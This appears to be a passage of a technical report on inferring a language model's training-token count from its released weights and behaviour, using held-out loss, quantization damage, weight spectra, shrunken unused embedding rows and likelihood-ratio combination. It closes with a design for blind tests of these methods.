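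How well these numbers can be used to estimate D for other models depends on how much they vary for reasons other than D. Measuring that variation would take several runs at each of the four token counts, with different random starting weights, peak learning rates and strengths of weight decay. If changing the weight decay at 20 tokens per parameter moves the numbers as far as going to 400 tokens per parameter does, an evaluator can't estimate D from them, either directly or with a trained predictor.

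The singular vectors, the directions in U and V, keep changing after the singular values have settled. They are harder to use because a single set of weights gives no earlier directions to compare them with, but an evaluator can get a comparison by training the model a little further. When Borodin and colleagues further trained the model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, a few attention heads turned far more than the rest, and some turned only for particular subjects. In the model pretrained on 20 billion tokens, the change was spread more evenly over the heads.

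Borodin and colleagues found a similar ordering when they trained two copies of each model further on different subjects, averaged the copies' weights in various proportions and tested the mixtures. For the model with 20 billion pretraining tokens, the mixtures scored below a straight line between the two copies' scores. At 400 billion tokens they fell roughly on the line, and at 4 trillion they were slightly above it.

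Training two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens each would take about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, a quarter of the computation needed to train the Chinchilla-optimal version from scratch. The mixtures also did better in larger models. After 4 trillion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model's mixtures were clearly above the line, even though it had fewer tokens per parameter than the 1-billion-parameter model. The evaluator would therefore need reference models of about the same size, with known token counts, and would have to train copies of each.

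## Can a predictor trained on known models, or some other trace, do better?

No single statistic of the weight spectrum tracks the token count well, but a predictor could combine many statistics and learn which ones matter. A researcher would train many models with known histories, fit a function that maps their weights to those histories, and apply it to a model whose history is unknown. This has worked for counting the images in a fine-tuning set and, under narrow conditions, for telling how long a tiny image network has trained.

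### Counting images from a fine-tuning update

Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, worked with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. People often adapt it to a particular subject with LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W alone and learns a small update made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the update has at most 32 nonzero singular values, however large W is. The method, called DSiRe, uses these values as follows:

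1. Fine-tune the model many times on image sets of known sizes.
2. Compute the singular values of the update matrices in every layer.
3. For an unknown model, find the known model whose singular values are most similar, separately for each layer.
4. Look up the size of the image set behind each layer's match, and report the size that comes up most often.

For most tests, the researchers used 90 known models, one for each of six sizes of 15 image collections, and tested DSiRe on models fine-tuned on 35 other collections. They also tried a simpler version that uses only the Frobenius norm of each update.

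| Possible set sizes | Exactly right, DSiRe | Exactly right, norm only | Average error, DSiRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69% | 65% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86% | 85% | 1.5 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 92% | 87% | 42 images |

Guessing at random would be right 17% to 20% of the time, so the weights clearly contain information about the size of the training set. But that size is the number of distinct images, not the equivalent of D. All the models trained for the same number of steps, 1,200 in the standard recipe, so they all processed about the same number of images, counting repeats. Smaller sets produced larger updates, which Salama and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With a set of 50 images, a model processes each image at least 24 times in 1,200 steps, whereas a large language model usually processes its text once or twice and has little chance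 to overfit.

Pretrained weights also include their random starting values, which developers seldom release, whereas a LoRA update contains only the change made by fine-tuning. The method can only return a dataset size already on its list, so it needs known models with dataset sizes near the true one. Salama and colleagues suggest pretraining as a future application, which they say would require much larger datasets and weight matrices.

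Even within fine-tuning, accuracy fell when the recipe changed. Flipping some training images left to right, a common way to add variety, cut it from 86% to 60% in the middle row of the table.

### Predicting the epoch of small image networks

Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, studied a problem closer to estimating D. They trained small image classifiers from scratch, saved them after every epoch (one pass over the training data), and tried to predict the epoch from the weights.

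One obstacle is that the same network can appear in many forms. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weight matrices but not what the network computes. A layer with 10 neurons has 3.6 million such orderings. Schürholt and colleagues therefore trained an encoder, a network that compresses the weights into a short list of numbers, on many reordered copies of each classifier. Then they fitted a linear function from those numbers to the epoch and scored it on classifiers it had never seen. (DSiRe avoids the problem because reordering the rows or columns of a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged.)

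The scores in the table are the R² values of the best predictor.

| Classifiers | What varied between them | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 weights, tiny images of Tetris shapes | starting weights only | 97% |
| 100 weights, Tetris shapes | also activation function, initialization method and learning rate | 17% |
| 4,970 weights, four standard image sets | seven training settings, with the random seed fixed | 50–53% |
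| Small networks, handwritten digits | training settings, with five random seeds for each combination | about 10% |

Both Tetris groups trained for 75 epochs. Always guessing the middle epoch would give a typical error of about 22 epochs. An R² of 97% reduces that to about 4, but an R² of 17% reduces it only to about 20.

The learning rate probably explains much of the drop. In the second group it ranged from 0.001 to 0.00001, so the sum of the learning rates over 75 epochs at the lowest rate is smaller than over one epoch at the highest. The weights show roughly how far training has moved them, which depends on the rate as much as on the number of steps. A better encoder would not solve this. Simple statistics of each layer, such as the mean and variance of its weights, did almost as well as the encoder on both Tetris groups.

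The predictor transferred poorly to networks trained on other data. Schürholt and colleagues trained it on networks for one set of images, then used it to rank networks for another by generalization gap, the difference between accuracy on training images and on new ones. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The encoder averaged 0.43 on the image set it was built for and 0.13 on the other three.

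Later work from the same group scales the encoder up. Schürholt's doctoral thesis (2024), also titled *Hyper-Representations*, describes cutting the weights into short pieces so that one encoder can handle networks of different sizes and architectures. Its results on unseen architectures are for generating new weights, not for inferring a network's history. Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, use the encoder to forecast how accurate a partly trained network will become. They still train a separate predictor for each collection of networks and test it on other networks from the same collection. They also give the predictor the current epoch, which someone estimating D doesn't have.

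### Too few language models to learn from

A predictor for language models would need hundreds of examples, but few are available. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) name four model families released with both their training data and their recipe: OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia. They add their own model, which has 1.6 billion parameters and a public checkpoint every 100 steps.

Checkpoints make the pool look larger than it is. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses Pythia checkpoints up to step 143,000 and copies of GPT-2 in two sizes, with four random seeds each, up to step 400,000. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other closely, so a predictor tested on one after training on its neighbors would seem more accurate than it is. To avoid this, Schürholt and colleagues kept all the checkpoints of a network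 on the same side of the split. The GPT-2 copies count as eight examples under that rule, one per training run. Most checkpoints also predate the final learning-rate decay, so they differ from finished models.

Training the predictor requires each model's token count D but not its exact recipe, so the 257 base models that Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues checked would qualify. However, those models also differ in architecture, optimizer, data and release date, and these differences correlate with D. For example, every Qwen3 model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a predictor could learn to recognize the family from its vocabulary size and answer "36 trillion" without learning anything about the effects of long training. It would then fail on models from unfamiliar developers.

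Training the example models specially would solve this, but it could take a lot of compute. A researcher might train 90 models, as many as DSiRe used, each with 8 billion parameters, half on 20 tokens per parameter and half on 1,875. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, this would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the European threshold for systemic risk. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of N, so 90 models with 100 million parameters each would take only 5 × 10²¹ operations, less than one Chinchilla-optimal 8-billion-parameter model. That is feasible, but the predictor would then have to extrapolate to models 80 times larger, and nobody has shown that it could.

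### Tokens that never appear in training

A more promising trace is in a few rows of the embedding table, the matrix that turns each token into a vector. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, sometimes on different text, so its vocabulary can include tokens that rarely appear in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these under-trained tokens. A well-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2's vocabulary. In most of the models the paper examined, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained, and the models often couldn't repeat these tokens when asked.

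Land and Bartolo found the tokens by looking for short rows. In OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public, the length of a row tracked how often its token had appeared, over ten orders of magnitude. This happens because weight decay shrinks every row during training. Updates balance the shrinking for ordinary tokens, but a token that never appears receives no updates, so its row only shrinks.

That gives a possible clock. If η is the learning rate at a given step and λ the strength of weight decay, each step multiplies the row by (1 − ηλ). Starting from length r₀, its length after T steps is

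r = r₀ × (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ) ≈ r₀ × e^(−λ × T × average η)

Solving for T and multiplying by the number of tokens per step gives

D ≈ tokens per step × ln(r₀/r) / (λ × average η)

The calculation for the 8-billion-parameter example assumes 4 million tokens per step, an average learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1. The Chinchilla-optimal model trains for 40,000 steps, so the exponent is −0.4 and an unused row keeps 67% of its length. The model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.75 million steps, so the exponent is −37.5 and the row keeps 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of its length. The next table shows the effect of other settings.

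| Tokens per step | Weight decay | Length left after 160 billion tokens | Length left after 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.1 | 67% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 16 million | 0.1 | 90% | 0.008% |
| 4 million | 0.01 | 96% | 2.4% |

The exponent is proportional to D, so the two cases differ by a factor of 94 in a quantity anyone can measure from the files. An evaluator who kept the earlier dividing line of 194 tokens per parameter could be wrong about the settings by a combined factor of 9.7 and still classify both models correctly. The last row of the table is just outside that margin. An evaluator who assumed a decay of 0.1 when the developer had used 0.01 would put the longer run at 1.5 trillion tokens, slightly below the line. The margin for quantization damage is a factor of 3.2.

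The starting length r₀ is also unknown, though developers often draw the starting values with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives a row of 4,096 numbers a length of about 1.3. Guessing r₀ wrong by a factor of two shifts the exponent by 0.7. This is a 2% error in D for the long run but more than the whole exponent for the short run, so the clock can show that the run was short but not how short. The loss method is instead imprecise for long runs.

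### A test on a model with 5 trillion tokens

The clock follows from the optimizer's update rule, but real training software might not match it exactly. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the shrinkage for a different purpose in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. They trained four small models whose vocabulary included 500 tokens that never appeared in the training text. In the model with separate input and output tables and ordinary weight decay, all 500 rows shrank by the predicted factor, (1 − 0.0003)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41, to five significant digits.

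They then examined OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens in about 1.22 million steps. Its embedding table has 251 rows with a length below one millionth. None of the corresponding tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did appear had a row between 0.11 and 0.60 long. Of the 251 rows, 250 were between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹² long. The exponent is therefore about −26.3, which is within the range of −26 to −27 predicted from the published schedule.

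The lengths of the 250 rows vary by 1.59%, close to the roughly 1.56% expected from random starting values in a table of this width. The rows look like the original random rows multiplied by one common factor, as they should if only weight decay had changed them. An evaluator can make the same check on an unknown model.

Liu and colleagues did not use their result to estimate D, but doing so is simple. With OLMoE's published settings, an exponent of −26.3 gives between 5.0 and 5.2 trillion tokens, within 3% of the true number. An evaluator who didn't know those settings and used the generic ones from the 8-billion-parameter example would get 10.5 trillion, about twice the true number. This is only one model, and its developers documented everything, but no other signal has given as close an estimate for a run of this length.

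An unknown learning rate can cause larger errors, because the clock measures the sum of the learning rates. The shortest rows in NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B are about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁶ long. This implies about 32 trillion tokens with the generic settings, but about 5 trillion with a schedule that peaks at 0.0012, three times OLMoE's peak. The clock also doesn't measure how many tokens the developer fed in at each step.

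### When the clock stops or never starts

Many models use one table for both input and output, which is called tied embeddings. At every step, training lowers the probability of every wrong token, including those that never appear, so all the rows keep receiving updates. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 open model repositories and found no near-zero rows for usable tokens in any of the 101 with tied embeddings. Many of the smallest models have tied embeddings, including Qwen3 0.6B, which has the highest ratio of tokens to parameters of any model mentioned so far. The clock is therefore missing from some of the most overtrained models.

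Other developers exempt the embeddings from weight decay. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that OLMo 2 does this because decay made the embeddings of earlier OLMo models so small that the gradients in the first layers became too large. According to Land and Bartolo, Pythia's training software applies decay only to the rows used at each step, so unused rows don't decay either. They add that developers often don't document these choices well.

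We therefore can't infer anything about D from rows of normal length. Of the 190 surveyed repositories with separate tables, 67 had near-zero rows for usable tokens. These included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but not Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

Estimating training tokens from how much the padding rows shrank can give a very wrong answer if their table was exempt from weight decay. The 243 padding rows of Qwen3.8-27B have a typical length of 0.23. If they had been initialized with the common standard deviation of 0.02, their initial length would have been 1.43, and the generic settings would imply 0.73 trillion training tokens. That is 27 per parameter, which is almost Chinchilla-optimal, but only about a fiftieth of what Qwen3 trained on. More likely, the rows started out shorter and never shrank.

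Near-zero rows are much harder to explain away. Only a long run produces them, unless the learning rate or weight decay is unusually high, and a developer has no obvious reason to create them on purpose. They also survive fine-tuning, because a token missing from the fine-tuning data still receives no updates. The survey found them in assistants such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as well as in base models. The evaluator should measure padding rows or reserved tokens, since fine-tuning can move the rows of tokens that mark conversation turns away from zero.

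The number format of the released file can hide the exact training length. Float16 rounds anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, while bfloat16 can store numbers down to about 10⁻³⁸. A row of exact zeros in a float16 file still gives a lower limit. With the generic settings and the usual starting values, a row takes at least 5.4 trillion tokens to shrink that far.

A developer could hide a long run by filling the unused rows with random numbers, which would hardly affect the model on ordinary text. Other developers may remove the trace unintentionally. Liu and colleagues studied near-zero rows because they disrupt further training in newer architectures such as Mamba, which replace some or all of the attention layers. When they continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, these rows caused numerical overflows that wiped out the new data's contribution in about 20% of steps. They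 recommend that developers switch off weight decay for input embeddings by default, and models trained that way will not have the trace.

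## How can the signals be combined, and how would one measure their error rates?

None of the signals gives a dependable value of D by itself. Often, though, an evaluator only has to choose between two descriptions of a model: Chinchilla-optimal, with 20 tokens per parameter, or heavily overtrained, with about 1,900. The usual tool for weighing evidence between two hypotheses is the likelihood ratio:

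likelihood ratio = p(evidence | overtrained) / p(evidence | Chinchilla-optimal)

A ratio of 10 means that the evidence is ten times as probable if the model is overtrained. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless, and one below 1 favors the Chinchilla-optimal hypothesis. The ratio is not the probability that the model is overtrained, because that also depends on how common overtrained models are. Bayes' rule connects the two:

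odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

### The loss of the 8-billion-parameter model

On the 240-run curve, the 8-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.157 nats if it is Chinchilla-optimal and 2.022 if it trained on 15 trillion tokens. The gap, d, is 0.135. Suppose the combined error in the measurement and the curve follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a measured loss x,

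ln(likelihood ratio) = d × (2.0895 − x) / σ²

where 2.0895 is the midpoint between the two predictions. If x falls exactly on the overtrained prediction, this becomes d²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.05 the ratio is e^3.6, or about 38. With σ = 0.1 it is e^0.9, or about 2.5. Doubling the uncertainty turns fairly strong evidence into almost none.

Both values of σ, 0.05 and 0.1, are realistic. A standard error of 0.03 for E, a spread of 0.034 between developers' recipes and a measurement error of 0.02 combine to 0.05. The total is close to 0.1 if the evaluator also can't tell whether the model's recipe is five times as efficient as the curve's. An efficiency gain of that size, split evenly between parameters and tokens, lowers the loss by about 0.085. An evaluator who used the midpoint as the dividing line would misclassify about 9% of models at σ = 0.05 and 25% at σ = 0.1.

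These figures assume that the evaluator knows σ. In practice it has to come from the scatter of a few reference models around the curve, and an estimate from a small sample could easily be too low. The normal distribution then gives way to Student's t, which allows for large surprises. With n reference models and a measured scatter of s, the ratio for a loss exactly on the overtrained prediction is

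(1 + d² / (s² × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 1)))^(n/2)

With s = 0.05, this gives about 9 for four reference models, 16 for ten and 29 for forty. An evaluator with four reference models has much weaker evidence than the figure of 38 suggests, even if all four lie close to the curve.

A likelihood ratio also compares only the two hypotheses it is given. A model trained on 2 trillion tokens would have a loss of 2.056 and a ratio of 6 in favor of overtraining, although it has only 250 tokens per parameter. A loss of 1.90 would give a ratio of about 28,000, but 1.90 is well below the lowest loss the curve allows at this size, so leaked test text or a much better recipe would be a likelier explanation than either hypothesis. The evaluator should therefore check that the loss is plausible under at least one hypothesis before trusting the ratio.

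At 70 billion parameters, the predicted losses differ by only 0.06 nats, so even with σ = 0.05, a loss exactly equal to the overtrained prediction gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.

### Adding quantization damage

How much evidence quantization damage adds depends on what determines the damage. If it depends only on how training ended, a given amount of damage is equally probable under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If it grows with D as in Kumar's law, 4-bit damage should be about 0.04 nats for the Chinchilla-optimal model and 0.40 nats for the overtrained one, and the natural logarithms of these values differ by 2.3.

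Predictions from Kumar's law were off by factors of 1.6 to 6 for the four published 4-bit measurements of Llama 3 8B, which suggests an uncertainty of about 1.2 in the logarithm. Damage of exactly 0.40 would then give a ratio of 6.3, but none of the real measurements were that high. The table applies the calculation to these measurements, assuming that the loss exactly matched the overtrained prediction and that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

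| Llama 3 8B, rounded to 4 bits | Damage (nats) | Ratio from damage, if it grows with D | Combined ratio, σ = 0.05 | Combined ratio, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, grouped weights | 0.064 | 0.34 | 13 | 0.8 |
| Wikipedia text, no groups | 0.138 | 1.15 | 44 | 2.9 |
| Web text, grouped weights | 0.123 | 0.96 | 37 | 2.4 |
| Web text, no groups | 0.249 | 3.0 | 114 | 7.4 |
| Any of them, if damage depends only on how training ended | – | 1 | 38 | 2.5 |

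When the loss is accurate, the damage hardly affects the answer. Starting from even odds, every combined ratio in the fourth column gives a probability of at least 93% that the model is overtrained. When the loss is inaccurate, the choice of test text and rounding settings can determine the answer, and the ratio in the first row slightly favors the wrong one. An evaluator who can't choose between the two accounts has to average over them, which moves the ratio further towards 1. If each account gets half the weight, and the second predicts damage around the midpoint with the same spread, the ratio of 3.0 falls to about 1.5.

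### Evidence that shares a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the errors in the signals are independent. Here they are not, because learning-rate decay both lowers the loss and raises the damage, as it did in SmolLM3. A model with unusually thorough decay therefore looks overtrained by both measures, and multiplying the two ratios counts the decay twice.

If the errors have a correlation ρ, and d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between the two hypotheses divided by their standard deviations, evidence that falls on both overtrained predictions gives

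ln(likelihood ratio) = (d₁² − 2ρd₁d₂ + d₂²) / (2(1 − ρ²))

Here d₁ is 2.7 for the loss at σ = 0.05, and d₂ is 1.9 for damage that follows Kumar's law. The combined ratio is about 240 if ρ = 0. It is 48 if ρ = 0.5, only slightly above the 38 from the loss alone.

Nobody has measured ρ, and even its sign depends on how developers end their runs. Averaging checkpoints can lower both the loss and the damage. When *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* averaged checkpoints from the OLMo-1B run, the averaged model performed better than the final checkpoint both before and after rounding. A higher peak learning rate can lower the damage while leaving the loss almost unchanged.

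The loss and the unused embedding rows also both depend on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If large batches made that sum unusually small for a given D, both methods would underestimate the token count by about the same factor, and their agreement would look like confirmation even though both were wrong.

Repeated measurements of one signal raise the same difficulty. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) compares how well models complete passages from 37 famous texts, using prompts of six lengths for each text. A model that knows one text unusually well will do better on it at all six lengths, so Nikolić averaged the six results into one score per text and tested the 37 scores. Similarly, the losses that D uses from ten samples of the same website should be averaged and counted as one piece of evidence.

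### Unused embedding rows

Near-zero rows for tokens that never appeared in training are the strongest evidence of overtraining, but their absence is only weak evidence against it. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 67 of the 190 repositories with separate input and output tables had such rows, or about 35%. If 35% of overtrained models have them, and 1% of Chinchilla-optimal models have them for some other reason, finding them gives a likelihood ratio of 35 in favor of overtraining. Not finding them gives 0.65/0.99, or about 0.66, which favors Chinchilla-optimal training by only 1.5 to 1.

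The 1% is a guess, and it limits how strong the evidence can be. In MiniCPM5-2B, the 478 tokens reserved for future use have embeddings of exactly zero, and Zhang and colleagues think the developer zeroed them. An evaluator who mistook those zeros for the effect of weight decay would infer a very long training run. Comparing the lengths of the embedding rows, as in the OLMoE check, would prevent this.

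### What the release date and developer already suggest

The prior, meaning the odds before any measurement, can matter as much as the loss. Epoch AI's table has six dense models from 2023 with 16 billion parameters or fewer and a known ratio of tokens to parameters. Three are below the dividing line of 83 tokens per parameter: InCoder-6.7B at 11, Jais at 30 and StarCoder at 65. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, which covers flagship open models from 2024 to early 2026, lists nine dense models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and known token counts. The lowest ratio among them is 343, for Microsoft's Phi-3 medium.

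These nine models come from only five developers, so they are closer to five independent examples than nine. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for small samples, adds one to each count. That gives prior odds of 6 to 1 that a small dense model released since 2024 is overtrained, and even odds for one from 2023.

With prior odds of 6 to 1 in favor of overtraining, a loss exactly on the Chinchilla-optimal prediction does not always change the answer. At σ = 0.1, the odds fall to 2.4 to 1 but still favor overtraining. At σ = 0.05, they become 6.4 to 1 in favor of Chinchilla-optimal training, but only about 1.4 to 1 if the evaluator had just four reference models with that scatter.

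The developer's earlier models also allow a numerical guess. Alibaba's Qwen models went from 3 trillion tokens in Qwen1.5 to 7, 18 and then 36 trillion in the next three generations. LG's EXAONE went from 6.5 to 14 trillion, and Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma from 13 to 14 trillion. Doubling the previous generation's count would have come within a factor of two each time. For Llama 3, doubling would have given 4 trillion tokens, but the model trained on 15 trillion. For a new model from an established developer, this guess doesn't require the weights and is about as accurate as the better estimates from loss or damage.

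A prior built from published token counts may not fit models whose developers don't publish them, which are the models that need an estimate. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents of 41 releases from 17 model families and found that 23 of the 27 open-weight releases, and all 14 of the more fully open ones, gave the size of the training data. But they usually included a release only if it had a technical report, so the sample leaves out many undocumented models. Within families, the overall disclosure score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between one release and the next, and rose in six. An older report may therefore be the best source of information about a newer model.

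### The signals compared

The third column of the table assumes that the reference models share the unknown model's training recipe.

| Signal | What it needs | What it separates under matched recipes | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | base model, unseen text, a curve or reference models from the same period | 20 from 1,900 tokens per parameter at 8 billion parameters; weak at 70 billion | better recipe, different training text, leaked test text, fine-tuning |
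| Quantization damage | the same text, and reference models rounded in the same way | possibly 20 from 1,900; no one has tested this with the same ending for each run | different learning-rate decay, peak rate or checkpoint averaging; low-precision training |
| Spectra of attention heads | weights only, plus reference models with the same architecture and optimizer | 20 from 100 or more, in one family of 1-billion-parameter models | unknown variation with weight decay and optimizer; no agreed way to count peaks |
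| Unused embedding rows | weights, a list of unused tokens, a guess at learning rate, weight decay and batch size | 20 from 1,900; D to within about a factor of two in the one model checked | shared input and output tables, no weight decay on embeddings, rows set to zero by hand |
| Release date, size and developer | public records | whether overtraining is normal for such a model | unusual developers; models outside the published record |

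A developer who deliberately altered the weights could defeat any of the signals taken from the files.

### Designing a blind test

The standard deviations in these calculations are educated guesses. Measuring them would require a test in which one person estimates token counts without knowing the true counts and someone else compares the two. No one appears to have published such a test for training token counts.

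Nikolić's study of parameter counts comes closest. It condensed each model's accuracy on the famous texts into one number and fitted a curve to predict size from that number, using 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Nikolić then left out each model in turn, refitted the curve on the other 18 and predicted the missing size. All 19 predictions were within a factor of two. However, Llama 3.1 70B stayed in the fit when Llama 3.3 70B was left out, and vice versa, so the test was easier than estimating the size of a model from an unfamiliar developer. Nikolić also notes that if training duration had varied widely while size stayed constant, the single number would have reflected duration instead. That suggests trying the same method on models of one size with different token counts.

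Public checkpoints could supply the material for a test of D.

| Suite | Parameters | Tokens at the end of the run | Tokens per parameter | Value and weakness for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | up to 12B | 0.3T | 25 to about 4,300 | many sizes; learning rate falls during the run |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4T–6T | 190 to 4,000 | large sizes; slow decay, then a steep one |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11T | 3,700 | constant learning rate for most of the run |
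| Apertus | 8B | 15T | 1,875 | same N and D as the worked example; erratic quantization damage |
| Amber | 7B | 1.3T | 190 | a spike in the loss raised its damage |
| open-sci-ref | 0.13B–1.7B | 0.05T, 0.3T or 1T | 29 to 2,300 | finished runs at several token counts; shared embedding tables |

The last suite is *open-sci-ref-0.02*, for which Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained four model sizes on nine text collections with one documented recipe. Every reference run ends with a learning-rate decay over its last 20%. Many of the runs have the same N and D and differ only in the text, so the spread of their estimates would directly measure the error that comes from the training data.

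The other suites' public checkpoints mostly predate the final learning-rate decay, so a fair test has to finish training them, varying the token count and the ending separately. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* did this on a small scale with its 160-million-parameter model. A larger version could start from checkpoints at about 20, 60, 200, 600 and 1,900 tokens per parameter, wherever a suite reaches that far, and finish each one with a short decay to zero, a long decay to zero, and a constant rate followed by averaging. Each original run would yield up to 15 finished models, and comparing them would show whether damage depends on D, the ending, or both.

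The early checkpoints should exist, since *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) drew about 20 checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of each of several models, including Amber and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which would reach 20 tokens per parameter at about 140 billion tokens. The extra training is also feasible, because decaying the learning rate over a further 10% of the tokens takes a tenth of the computation already used, or 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations for an 8-billion-parameter model at 160 billion tokens. SmolLM3 and Apertus are the best starting points, because their learning rates stayed constant for most of the run, unlike those of Pythia and OLMo 2.

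The finished models can also supply a reference curve if their ratios are spread widely enough. In the check of Kricheli and colleagues, with β = 0.28, the five ratios have a condition number of 94, just under the limit of 100, while the two extremes alone have one of 50. Ratios in the middle make the size and data terms harder to separate, so the designer should put extra runs at the extremes, 20 and 1,900, and keep a few in between to check the shape of the curve.

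All models from one developer, including fine-tuned versions, should be in the same set, either calibration or test. The tokenizer identifies a model's family, so the estimation procedure has to be fixed before anyone sees the test models. Calibration can fail to carry over even between related models. Zhang and colleagues used the lengths of embedding rows to estimate how often particular tokens appeared in a model's training data. Length rose with frequency only up to a certain point, which was lower in Qwen3.5-9B than in Qwen3.8-27B, although the two have the same vocabulary.

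### Reporting the errors

Since mistakes in D multiply, the natural measure is the factor by which an estimate misses:

error factor = the larger of (estimated D / true D) and (true D / estimated D)

A useful report would give the median and 90th percentile of this factor for each family, and the share of models for which the method found no finite D. Leaving out those failures would make the loss method look most accurate on heavily overtrained models, where it fails most often. A factor below 9.7 is enough to distinguish 160 billion tokens from 15 trillion. The results should also be compared with a guess that ignores the weights, such as doubling the developer's previous token count, because a signal is useful only if it beats that guess.

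For the choice between two hypotheses, forensic science already has a score. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) describes its use on texts whose authorship is known, and recommends that the test cases resemble the real case as closely as possible. Applied to token counts, the score would be

C_llr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over overtrained models + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over Chinchilla-optimal models]

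where LR is the likelihood ratio the method reports. As *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) explains, a perfect system scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1. The score punishes confident mistakes heavily. Reporting a ratio of 38 costs 0.04 when it points the right way and 5.3 when it points the wrong way. A method that always claimed 38 to 1 would do worse than no method at all if it were wrong more than about 18% of the time.

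The public suites come from so few developers that even a perfect result on them would leave the error rate uncertain. If a method classified the models of all six families correctly, its error rate on a new family could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 10% would take 29 families without a mistake. The 15 variants from each run help separate the effects of the token count and the schedule, but they aren't 15 independent trials because they share one developer's data, tokenizer and architecture.
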